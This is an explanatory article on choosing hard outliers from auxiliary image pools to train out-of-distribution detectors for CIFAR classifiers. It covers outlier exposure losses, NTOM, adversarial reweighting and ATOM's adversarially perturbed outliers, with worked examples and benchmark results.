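# Choosing hard outliers from auxiliary data to train out-of-distribution detectors

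## What is outlier mining, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Outlier mining is a way of choosing training examples for a classifier that has to recognise when an input belongs to none of its classes. The classifier trains on its labelled data and on examples from a large collection of unrelated material, which it learns to reject. Most of that material soon becomes so easy to reject that more training on it changes almost nothing. Outlier mining therefore uses the partly trained classifier to score the collection, then continues training on the examples it still wrongly accepts or scores as borderline.

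The underlying problem is that a standard classifier has no way to reject an input. A network with ten classes divides its confidence among those classes whatever the input, and it often assigns nearly all of it to one. Classifiers are usually built on the premise that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption. This assumption fails in deployment, and the network's confidence gives little warning of it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, report that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number.

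In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the classifier's labelled training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are test-time inputs from outside that distribution, which the model should reject. In this literature, an outlier is a training example from a large unlabelled collection, called the auxiliary pool, that is treated during training as belonging to no ID class. The distinction between outliers and OOD data matters because nobody knows in advance what inputs a deployed model will receive, so the outliers used in training may represent them poorly.

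### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Researchers usually build the detector from a score S(x) and a threshold. The detector accepts an input if its score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. This is the largest class probability that the network computes from its raw outputs (the logits). Researchers have to choose the threshold using ID data because the OOD inputs are unknown, and they usually set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

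Under that convention, the detector wrongly rejects 5% of ID inputs. FPR95 measures the other error, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold, so lower is better. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input ranks as more in-distribution than a random OOD input, so random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID images and five OOD images. Fifteen of the ID images score above 0.7, four score between 0.6 and 0.7, and one scores 0.3. The OOD images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) and one of the five OOD images, the one at 0.7, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the share of the 100 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. This holds for all 75 pairs with the top fifteen ID images, 16 of the 20 pairs with the next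 four, and 2 of the 5 pairs with the last, so AUROC is 93%.

Papers differ in which class they treat as positive when reporting FPR95, so comparing their numbers requires checking the convention. The paper that introduced outlier exposure treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention.

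### Outlier exposure and its losses

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed training the classifier directly on outliers. Their objective adds a second loss on outliers, weighted by λ, to the usual classification loss on ID data. With images from the web as outliers, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 73.1% to 87.9% for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

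The gains carry over to kinds of input that the training never included, so the network is doing more than memorising the outliers. A house-number classifier trained against natural photographs became better at rejecting emoji-like icons. But the outlier pool has to be realistic and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Variety also mattered separately from size. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to thirty CIFAR-100 classes instead of ten raised its average precision-recall score from 78.5% to 85.1%, and going beyond fifty classes barely helped.

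Such a pool is not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but recordings of varied defects are scarce. The pool should also be separate from the test data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes the outliers and OOD test data in its benchmark from different groups of datasets to avoid leaking information. Hendrycks and colleagues had also kept the two disjoint.

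Three versions of the outlier loss recur in work on mining. Write p(c) for the softmax probability of class c, and K for the number of ID classes. The original version pushes the prediction on an outlier towards uniformity:

L_uniform = −(1/K) · [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(K)]

With ten classes, this loss reaches its minimum of log 10, about 2.3, when the model gives each class a probability of 0.1. A prediction of 0.99 for one class, with the remainder spread evenly, gives a loss of about 6.1. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the term a weight of 0.5 in their image experiments. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs only by a constant. They object to the uniform target because it ignores similarities between classes, such as a school bus resembling a truck more than it resembles a cat. Replacing the target with a softened copy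 of the model's own prediction lowered their FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by about 2.5 points.

The second version adds an output, class K+1, whose only job is to fire on outliers:

L_reject = −log p(K+1)

The probability of this rejection class then serves as the OOD score, where a high value means "reject", and an accepted input is labelled with the highest-scoring of the first K classes. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) built its mining method on this loss, with a weight of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that classifiers with a reject option were less competitive than ordinary ones, even with outlier exposure, so this was not the obvious choice at the time.

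The energy loss works on the logits f(1), …, f(K) before the softmax. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log[exp f(1) + … + exp f(K)]

and it is low when at least one logit is large. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy keeps their overall level, which is why it can separate inputs that look alike in confidence. The CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number from the opening example had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Liu and colleagues train with two squared penalties, averaged over ID data and outliers respectively:

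L_energy = max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The loss penalizes an ID example only if its energy is above the margin m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. The best margins on CIFAR-10 were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out, and the term had a weight of 0.1. (The paper's main text lists the candidate values for the two margins the other way round, and *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) reports −7 for m_in and −25 for m_out. Those settings would let an ID image and an outlier both have an energy of −15 without any penalty, so they are presumably a mistake.) On CIFAR-10, the energy loss gave an average FPR95 of 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for the uniform loss with the same data and training schedule. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 47.55% and 58.10%, respectively.

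### The usual pools and test sets

Most of the evidence on outlier mining comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, each with 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels. The other ingredients are nearly as standard:

- **TinyImages**: about 79 million 32 × 32 images from the web. Both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of it, so users first delete the CIFAR images.
- **TI-300K**: a subset of 300,000 TinyImages.
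- **ImageNet-RC**: random 32 × 32 crops of a downsampled ImageNet, with 1.28 million source images in 1,000 classes.
- **OOD test sets**: SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes), LSUN-crop and LSUN-resize (the same scene photographs, cropped or shrunk), and iSUN (more scenes).

Papers usually report the average over the six test sets. Four of the six consist of scenes, and two of those four start from the same photographs, so the average covers less variety than six unrelated test sets would. Chen and colleagues note that the auxiliary pool TinyImages still contains some ID material after the deletion. They expect little ID content in ImageNet-RC, even though some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, because a random crop will usually miss the object.

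### Why random outliers stop contributing

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their outliers at random. The weakness of doing so is visible in the arithmetic of the rejection-class loss. Let p stand for p(K+1). The derivative of −log p with respect to the rejection logit is p − 1, so the push on that output has size 1 − p. The pushes on the other K logits are their own probabilities, which together also add up to 1 − p. An outlier that the model scores at 0.02 therefore exerts a push of 0.98. One that it already scores at 0.999 exerts a push of 0.001, about a thousandth as much. (How far the network's weights then move depends on the image's features as well, but this factor multiplies everything.)

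In a batch of 128 outliers where 127 score 0.999 and one scores 0.02, the 127 easy ones together contribute 0.127 to the total, while the hard one contributes 0.98, nearly nine tenths of it. If hard outliers are rarer than one in 128, many batches contain none, and a full pass of computation on such a batch barely changes the network.

The other losses saturate too. Under the uniform loss, the gradient on each logit is p(c) − 1/K, which shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches uniform. An outlier contributes exactly zero to the energy loss once its energy exceeds m_out.

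In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, saturation set in early enough to affect most of training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with randomly chosen outliers. Every ten epochs, they drew 400,000 images from TinyImages and plotted a histogram of the current network's scores for them. The scores quickly clustered near 1, and the cluster grew as training went on. By epoch 30, easy examples dominated the distribution. This was a single run on one dataset, but half of each outlier batch carried small pixel changes designed to make the outliers harder to reject, which made early saturation less likely.

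Chen and colleagues illustrate this geometrically by drawing ID data as a few clusters in a plane and scattering outliers over everything outside them. An outlier far from every cluster is on the correct side of both a tight boundary and a very loose one, so only outliers close to the clusters can help to choose between the two.

Adding more random outliers helps little, as expected if their benefit saturates. Ming and colleagues tripled the number of random outliers for a CIFAR-100 detector trained with the energy loss. FPR95 moved from 19.25% to 19.19% and AUROC from 96.68% to 97.18%, while training time rose from 5.0 hours to 8.9. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that 50,000 images from TinyImages did almost as well as the larger number they normally used. The small gain from extra random outliers is an argument for mining, but a modest random sample already provides most of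 the benefit of outlier exposure, and better selection can improve only on what is left.

### The precedent in face and object detection

Computer vision researchers had encountered this problem decades earlier. A face detector examines every small window of a photograph, and almost none of the windows contains a face. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, handled the surplus of non-faces with a procedure they called bootstrapping, now better known as hard negative mining. Training starts with all the faces and a small random set of non-faces. The detector then searches more images, its false alarms are added to the non-faces, and training resumes. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade trained neural networks the same way in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, and stressed that this removed the need to hand-pick non-faces that cover everything a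 face is not.

In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) write that the imbalance in some object detectors can reach 100,000 background examples for every object. Their version of hard example mining has no separate search phase. At each training step, the network computes the loss on all candidate regions from two images, roughly 4,000 in total, removes near-duplicates, and learns only from the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. With one standard network, this raised mean average precision, the field's usual accuracy measure, by 2.4 points over the sampling rule then in use.

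Two differences count against applying the precedent from object detection directly to OOD detection. First, object detectors train on annotated images, so a region that overlaps no marked object is background, barring annotation errors. An auxiliary pool has no labels to confirm that its examples are outliers. Second, an object detector meets much the same sort of background in use as in training, whereas an OOD detector has to reject inputs from distributions that the pool may not resemble at all. Hard examples from the pool may not be informative about those inputs.

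Chen and colleagues describe hard example mining as unexplored in OOD detection, but Hendrycks and colleagues had tried it in one experiment in their 2018 paper, giving difficult outliers more weight in the loss. Detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on inputs such as noise. Easy outliers are evidently still useful, even when their gradients are near zero. They may help maintain part of the decision boundary, which can shift when the network is no longer trained on them.

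### Three meanings of "hard"

Papers on outlier mining use "hard" and "informative" in several senses, and an example can be hard in one sense but not in another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a rejection class, and its auxiliary pool contains a photograph of a school bus. The network classifies the photograph as a truck with near certainty and gives the rejection class a probability of 0.02. The photograph is a hard outlier in the plain sense that the model confidently mistakes it for ID data.

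A blurred picture of farm machinery with a rejection probability of 0.5 is an uncertain case rather than a confident mistake. In training, it pushes the network about half as hard as the school bus does, but a small shift of the boundary can change whether it is accepted or rejected. Ming and colleagues define an outlier as close to the boundary when its outlier logit is near zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The deployed detector may use a different threshold. For example, if the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images and that puts it at 0.05, the detector rejects the farm machinery by a wide margin.

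Finally, the pool may still contain a photograph of an actual truck after the CIFAR images are deleted. The network again gives the rejection class a probability of 0.02, which is correct this time because the photograph is a false outlier. The loss raises that probability exactly as strongly as it does for the school bus, even though it should stay low.

Selection rules target different kinds of hard outliers. NTOM, the simpler of the two methods in Chen and colleagues' paper, ranks candidates by rejection probability and selects those with low values, optionally skipping the very lowest. Chen and colleagues describe the selected examples as ones about which the detector is uncertain, but the lowest-ranked are confident mistakes. POEM targets the undecided region and finds it by sampling among plausible models. Later methods select for more than difficulty. *DOS* (2023) groups the candidates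 by their features and picks the most informative one from each group, while *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) balances outliers that resemble common ID classes against those that resemble rare ones. None of these criteria uses a label for the candidate. A rule that ranks by rejection probability alone cannot distinguish the school bus from the truck, since both score 0.02.

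## How does mining by confidence work?

Greedy mining ranks the auxiliary pool by the current model's score and takes outliers from the hard end of the ranking. Two methods of this kind, both from 2020, differ in how often they select outliers. *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2020) learns a weight for every image in the pool, then uses the weights to draw one small subset for all later training. NTOM, by Chen and colleagues, is simpler and selects new outliers every epoch.

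### Learning weights on the pool

Li and Vasconcelos wanted to find a subset of the auxiliary pool that would train about as good a detector as the whole pool does. Such a pool is often tens of times larger than the ID training set, and anyone who retrains the classifier has to store and process it again.

Their starting point is ordinary outlier exposure with the uniform loss:

L(θ; D, B) = L_in(θ; D) + α · L_out(θ; B)

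Here θ stands for the network's parameters, D for the labelled ID data and B for the pool. L_in is the classification loss, L_out is the average uniform loss over the pool, and α is 0.5. They use the Kullback–Leibler version of the uniform loss, which subtracts log K, so an exactly uniform prediction has a loss of zero. Now let S be a subset of the pool containing at most a fraction γ of it, and let θ*(S) be the parameters that result from training on S instead of B. The best subset is the one that minimizes

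L(θ*(S); D, B)

so the network trains on the subset but answers for its loss on the entire pool. Nobody can solve this exactly, since each candidate subset would need its own trained network and the number of subsets is astronomical. Li and Vasconcelos therefore replace the choice between keeping and dropping outlier i with a continuous weight w(i), which is at least zero:

L_out(θ; w) = [w(1)·ℓ(1) + w(2)·ℓ(2) + …] / [w(1) + w(2) + …]

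where ℓ(i) is the uniform loss on outlier i. An outlier with a weight of 2 counts as if the pool contained it twice.

In their experience, adjusting the parameters and the weights in turn to lower this loss stalls after a few rounds. With the classifier held fixed, the simplest way to lower the weighted loss is to move weight onto outliers whose predictions are already nearly uniform. These outliers are easy, so the next round of training has almost nothing to correct.

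Their remedy is to make the weights work against the classifier. The algorithm starts from a network pre-trained on ID data, with every weight at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the ID loss and the weighted outlier loss.
2. Move the parameters a small step *down* the gradient of L_in + α · L_out.
3. Move the weights a small step *up* the gradient of L_out.

In the third step, the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to w(i) is ℓ(i) minus the current weighted average loss, all divided by the sum of the weights. An outlier gains weight if its loss is above average and loses weight if it is below. For example, if three outliers each have a weight of 1 and their losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, the average loss is 1.2 and the gradients are −0.33, −0.27 and +0.60. A step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.67, 0.73 and 1.60, so the third outlier has the most weight in the classifier's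 training loss. Once its loss drops below the average, its weight starts to fall.

The algorithm approximates a minimax problem in which the parameters minimize the weighted loss and the weights maximize it. Li and Vasconcelos present this as their original objective with the sign reversed, which is not quite right, because reversing the sign would mean searching for the subset that trains the *worst* classifier. Even in the minimax problem, fully maximizing over the weights would put all the weight on the single outlier with the highest loss. Small steps and a changing classifier keep the weight spread out. The case for the method therefore depends more on experiments than on the derivation.

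The method samples the final subset at random according to the weights rather than taking only the top-ranked images, so some easy outliers are included. It selects each image independently, with a probability of γ times the image's weight divided by the average weight, capped at 1. At γ = 10%, an image of average weight has a 10% chance of selection, one with five times the average weight has a 50% chance, and one with ten times the average or more is always selected.

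### What the resampled subsets achieved

The outlier pool was ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, so a 10% subset has about 128,000 images and a 1% subset about 12,800. A 40-layer wide residual network was trained on in-distribution (ID) data alone for 100 epochs, then for 50 more with outliers. The six test sets were Textures, LSUN, SVHN, Places and two kinds of synthetic noise. FPR95 is a false-alarm rate on ID images, as in the original outlier exposure paper.

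| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC | Tiny ImageNet: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.45 / 90.72 | 54.81 / 76.71 | 62.41 / 72.01 |
| Whole pool | 2.21 / 99.41 | 8.51 / 97.03 | 3.77 / 99.39 |
| Random 10% | 2.85 / 99.14 | 11.08 / 96.08 | 8.17 / 98.19 |
| Resampled 10% | 1.94 / 99.37 | 6.40 / 97.76 | 1.25 / 99.64 |

(Tiny ImageNet is a labelled set of 100,000 training images, unrelated to the pool TinyImages.)

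Most of the improvement over training without outliers comes from adding any outliers. Resampling clearly helps further on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where training on a resampled tenth of the pool did better than training on all of it. On CIFAR-10, the resampled subset and the whole pool are practically tied, with each ahead on one measure. The Tiny ImageNet result calls for some caution because its classes come from ImageNet, the same source as the pool.

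Resampling's advantage over random selection grows as the subset shrinks. With 1% of the pool, the average precision-recall score on CIFAR-100 was 80.54% for resampled outliers and 63.84% for random ones. Training on the whole pool of 1.28 million images scored 81.16%, only slightly better than the roughly 12,800 resampled images. The gap between resampled and random outliers was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 94.50% against 91.54%. Resampled outliers also beat random ones when Li and Vasconcelos tried the 1% subsets with other training losses and detection scores.

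The images that gained the most weight are largely false outliers. For CIFAR-10, the five ImageNet classes that gained the most from resampling were sorrel (a chestnut horse), tabby, airliner, Egyptian cat and convertible. Li and Vasconcelos describe such classes as semantically close to the ID data, but CIFAR-10 already has classes for horses, cats, airplanes and automobiles. For CIFAR-100, which includes tigers and spiders, the list starts with tigers, jaguars and three kinds of spider.

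Their own analysis of the loss explains why this could matter. If training succeeds completely, the classifier gives class k the probability

c(x) · p(k | x) + [1 − c(x)] / K, where c(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + α · p_out(x)]

Here p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of ID data and outliers around the input x, and p(k | x) is the true probability of class k. With α = 0.5 and ten classes, if an image is certainly a cat and lies where the two densities are equal, c(x) is 0.67 and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.70. If resampling makes outliers five times as dense in that region, c(x) falls to 0.29 and the probability to 0.36. This drop is intended for outliers such as a school bus that resembles a truck, but the formula also lowers the classifier's confidence on real cats.

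The damage must have been limited, since the average false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 images was only 1.94%. The network may have been able to tell ImageNet cats from CIFAR cats because the two sets of photographs differ in framing and resizing. If a detector relied on such cues, its benchmark score would overstate its ability to detect out-of-distribution images.

### Reusing the subset

A subset selected with one classifier can also work for training another. Li and Vasconcelos used a 40-layer network to select a 1% subset for CIFAR-100, then trained a DenseNet, a different architecture, on that subset. The precision-recall score was 75.81%, compared with 66.96% for random outliers and 76.93% for a subset selected with the DenseNet itself. The same subset also worked for other in-distribution data. On Tiny ImageNet, it gave a score of 94.82%, slightly better than the 93.10% from a subset selected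 for that dataset.

Difficulty is therefore partly a property of the images, not just of one model at one moment. In one exception to the pattern, a 28-layer wide residual network at γ = 10% scored 86.05% with a subset selected using the network itself and 86.71% with random outliers. That network already did well with random outliers, so better selection had little room to help.

### The selection step of NTOM

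NTOM has no learned weights. It trains with the rejection-class loss and scores each candidate by its current rejection probability. Chen and colleagues repeat the following procedure every epoch:

1. Draw N candidates at random from the pool.
2. Score every candidate with the current network.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Skip the first qN, where q is the skip fraction.
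5. Train for one epoch on the next n candidates, together with the ID data.

(ATOM selects outliers in the same way and then perturbs some of them during training.)

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network scored N = 400,000 candidates each epoch and trained on n = 100,000 of them. Each batch held 64 ID images and 128 outliers, so an epoch of about 780 batches passed once through the 50,000 ID images and once through the selected outliers. Over 100 epochs, the network scored 40 million candidates and trained on 10 million. Even with no repeats, the 40 million candidates would cover only about half of TinyImages.

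The skip fraction can range from 0 to 1 − n/N, so its maximum is 0.75 for these settings. For example, suppose there are eight candidates, with scores of 0.02, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, and n is 2. The method then selects a quarter of the candidates, as in the experiments, so each candidate in the example stands for 50,000 real ones.

| q | Skipped | Scores of the selected outliers | Ranks selected when N = 400,000 |
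|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 | 0.02, 0.15 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 0.125 | 1 of 8 | 0.15, 0.30 | 50,001 to 150,000 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 8 | 0.30, 0.45 | 100,001 to 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 8 | 0.80, 0.95 | 200,001 to 300,000 |
| 0.75 | 6 of 8 | 0.99, 0.999 | 300,001 to 400,000 |

With q = 0, the network trains on the outliers that it most confidently mistakes for ID data, which may not be the ones nearest the boundary. If the detector rejects everything above 0.5, the two nearest candidates are those at 0.45 and 0.30, which q = 0.25 selects and q = 0 does not. If the threshold is 0.05 instead, the two nearest are those at 0.02 and 0.15, which q = 0 does select.

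No fixed value of q keeps the selection near the boundary throughout training, because q sets a rank rather than a score. If only 20,000 of the 400,000 candidates still scored below 0.5 late in training, setting q to 0 would select all 20,000, along with 80,000 outliers that the network already rejects. Setting q to 0.125 would skip the 50,000 lowest-scoring candidates and so miss every remaining mistake.

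Chen and colleagues used q = 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The second value is surprising for a method meant to mine hard outliers, because it discards the harder half of the candidates. Each outlier's push on the rejection output is one minus its score. In the eight-candidate example, the two outliers selected with q = 0.5 have a combined push of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, compared with an average of 0.84 for two candidates picked at random. So when most scores are close to 1, a skip fraction of 0.5 gives weaker gradients than random selection, and larger gradients cannot be the reason to use it.

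Chen and colleagues explain that skipping the front of the list avoids contamination from near-duplicates of CIFAR images left in TinyImages, which tend to have the lowest scores. A larger q gives more protection but also discards more usable hard outliers.

They chose between the five values in the table using 10,000 separate images from TinyImages as stand-ins for OOD data. They picked the value with the lowest average error over four versions of those images, one unaltered and the others with corruptions, adversarial perturbations or both. So the chosen q may not be the best value for unaltered images. The stand-ins also come from the same source as the pool, and some of them may be false outliers.

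### A fixed subset compared with reselection

An image's learned weight adds up its above-average and below-average losses over the whole procedure, so one odd score hardly matters. NTOM doesn't carry scores over from one epoch to the next. Its first ranking is close to arbitrary because the network is still untrained in the first epoch, and a candidate's later scores don't affect whether the next draw includes it.

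Reselecting outliers lets NTOM adapt to changes in the classifier. A fixed subset eventually becomes easy, just as a random one does. With NTOM, the outliers that the network has learned to reject move down the list and others take their place. If the network loses the ability to reject some type of image, new images of that type score low in the next epoch and return to the front of the list, although a large q may then skip them.

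The two methods also measure difficulty differently. For NTOM, an outlier is hard if the rejection class gets little probability, however the other classes divide the rest, whereas the uniform loss depends on that division. Suppose a ten-class network moves from giving one class 0.99 to giving two classes 0.495 each, with the remainder spread evenly in both cases. The loss falls only from about 3.8 to 3.2, even though the maximum softmax probability, which Li and Vasconcelos use as the detection score, drops by half. Their weights can therefore favour an outlier to which the deployed detector already gives a fairly low confidence score.

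False outliers, which are auxiliary images that actually belong to an in-distribution (ID) class, are a problem for both NTOM and adversarial weighting. NTOM has a crude setting for handling them, but adversarial weighting has none. The loss on such an image may stay high for as long as training on the ID data pulls the model's prediction back towards the image's true class, and its weight then keeps growing.

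It is hard to say which scheme detects better, because neither paper tests the other's method and the two use different losses, main pools, test sets and definitions of FPR95. The choice depends more on the intended use. A fixed subset suits someone who expects to retrain many times and has little storage, provided they can process the entire pool once to learn the weights. Reselection needs the pool to be available throughout training but never has to process all of it.

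### Sorting outliers by the classes they resemble

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) draws, scores and sorts auxiliary examples as NTOM does, but sorts them by a different quantity. It deals with ID data in which a few head classes have many examples and the tail classes have few. In its version of CIFAR-100, the most common class has 500 training images and the least common has 5. Detectors trained on such data tend to misclassify OOD inputs as head classes and reject real tail-class examples as OOD.

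The method selects outliers at every training step. For a batch of 256 ID images, it draws 768 candidates and computes how much of each one's probability, counting only the ID classes, falls on tail classes. (The printed formula includes a logarithm that the verbal description lacks, and only the description makes sense.) It then sorts the candidates by this share and splits them into three equal groups: outliers that resemble tail classes, outliers that resemble head classes, and a "neutral" group in between. The network trains on equal numbers from each group for the first 150 of 200 epochs, then on neutral outliers alone for the last 50.

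The first phase of "informative outlier mining" does little selection. It takes a third of each group, so every candidate has the same one-in-three chance, as in a random draw, and the sorting only guarantees that each batch has the same mix. The neutral outliers of the second phase need not be hard. An outlier with a rejection probability of 0.99 counts as neutral if the remaining 0.01 is divided evenly between head and tail classes, but the detector has almost nothing left to learn from it.

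Mining still helped in the paper's ablation on the unbalanced CIFAR-100. Adding it to the method's losses for head and tail classes lowered FPR95 (again the false-alarm rate on ID data) from 65.81% to 63.33% and raised classification accuracy from 40.11% to 41.70%. The simplest alternative, a plain rejection-class loss with random outliers, had an FPR95 of 64.90%, about 1.6 points worse than the method with mining. More time on the mixed outliers worked better than more time on the neutral ones, which suggests that variety mattered at least as much as difficulty.

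## What does adversarial perturbation of the mined outliers add?

ATOM, the main method in the paper by Chen and colleagues, adds one step to NTOM by making small changes to half of the selected outliers so that the detector is more likely to accept them. Training on the altered copies is meant to protect the detector against people who deliberately alter inputs to get past it.

### How an attack on the detector works

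An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a model fail. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system that classifies traffic signs receives a photograph of a mailbox, which is OOD. The detector should reject the photograph, but it accepts a version with slightly changed pixels, and the classifier then classifies the mailbox as a 70 speed limit sign.

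An attacker is usually allowed to change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget written as 8/255. Such small changes can be enough to fool a detector because they add up across the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image. Suppose a detector gives an image a rejection probability of 0.999, which corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. If moving one colour value across its full range would shift the log-odds by only 0.1 on average, then moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the worst direction lowers the log-odds by about 9.6, and the rejection probability drops to about 0.06.

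To find the worst direction, the attacker computes the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish such attacks from the more familiar ones that aim to change the predicted class. The distinction matters when testing a defence. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that an earlier defence called OSAD had a detection AUROC of 81.3% under attacks on the predicted class but 54.4% under attacks on the detection score.

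Ordinary outlier exposure offers almost no protection against adversarially perturbed OOD inputs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.66% on clean OOD inputs to 99.94% under attack, while AUROC fell from 98.82% to 0.34%. The detector therefore nearly always scored the attacked images as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-10 images.

### Training against the worst nearby image

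ATOM's objective is the rejection-class loss with a maximum inside it:

minimize over θ: average of ℓ(x, y) on ID data + λ · average over mined outliers of [ max over δ of −log p(K+1 | x + δ) ]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, λ is 1, and δ is any perturbation that changes no colour value by more than 8/255. The inner maximum selects the version of the outlier that the detector is least likely to reject, and the outer minimization trains the network to reject it.

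Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so ATOM approximates it by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the following update five times:

x ← clip( x + (2/255) · sign[ gradient of −log p(K+1 | x) with respect to x ] )

Because each update uses only the sign of the gradient, every colour value moves by 2 levels, however small its gradient. The clipping step, or projection, brings back any value that is more than 8 levels from the original or outside the valid range. For example, a colour value of 100 may move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and its gradient stays positive, the five updates take it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107.

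Five steps do not always reach the worst image. A value that starts 8 levels below the original can end no more than 2 levels above it, even if the worst value is 8 levels above. The main test attack in the paper takes 40 steps of 1/255, enough to cross the permitted range, so the search is more thorough in testing than in training.

ATOM perturbs 64 of the 128 outliers in each batch and leaves the rest clean, so that the detector still learns from unaltered images. It never perturbs the ID images.

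ATOM mines outliers using only clean images, then perturbs them batch by batch using the current network. It therefore does not search the pool for the outliers that are hardest *after* perturbation. In the example above, the image with a score of 0.999 would rank near the easy end, although a small perturbation can make the network confidently wrong about it.

Perturbation also gives such an image a useful gradient. The size of the gradient at the rejection output rises from 0.001 for the clean image to about 0.94 for the perturbed one. This may help explain how ATOM can work on CIFAR-100 with a skip fraction of 0.5, which means it skips the harder half of the candidates.

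### Separating mining from perturbation

Chen and colleagues trained one detector with perturbation but randomly chosen outliers, one with mining but no perturbation (NTOM), and one with both. They tested each on clean OOD images and under three attacks. The bounded attack is the 40-step search just described. The corruption attack applies 15 ordinary kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and weather effects, at five levels of severity, and keeps whichever of the 75 results has the lowest rejection score. This attack needs only the detector's outputs, not its gradients. The combined attack applies the worst corruption, then the bounded attack.

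| FPR95 (%) | Clean | Corruption | Bounded | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Perturbation only | 2.65 | 42.28 | 44.31 | 65.17 |
| Mining only (NTOM) | 1.87 | 30.58 | 99.90 | 99.99 |
| Both (ATOM) | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Perturbation only | 51.50 | 99.70 | 70.33 | 99.80 |
| Mining only (NTOM) | 36.94 | 98.17 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Both (ATOM) | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |

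Most of the improvement on clean inputs comes from mining, so the perturbation step adds little for someone who expects no attacks. On CIFAR-100, adding mining to perturbation lowers FPR95 by 19.2 points, while adding perturbation to mining lowers it by 4.6. The corresponding differences on CIFAR-10 are about one point and 0.2 points, and NTOM has a slightly higher AUROC there than ATOM (99.28% against 99.20%).

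A detector needs training on perturbed outliers to withstand the bounded attack. NTOM, which trains on hard outliers without perturbing them, accepts nearly every attacked image as in-distribution on both datasets. Adding mining to perturbation lowers FPR95 by 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on CIFAR-100.

The comparison doesn't include a detector trained with the same rejection-class loss on random outliers, without mining or perturbation. Ordinary outlier exposure is the closest substitute, with a clean FPR95 of 3.66% on CIFAR-10 and 49.21% on CIFAR-100, but it uses the uniform loss. The table therefore can't show how much perturbation would help a detector trained without mining.

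It is also unclear whether hardness explains why mining helps under attack. When Chen and colleagues set the skip fraction to 0.75 on CIFAR-10, ATOM trained on the easiest quarter of the candidates, yet its FPR95 under the bounded attack was 21.87%. Their chosen setting gave 20.55%, and random outliers gave 44.31%. Some of the improvement over random outliers could come from skipping the hardest candidates, which removes false outliers that a random sample keeps. The ranking before perturbation may also matter less, since perturbing an easy outlier can make it hard.

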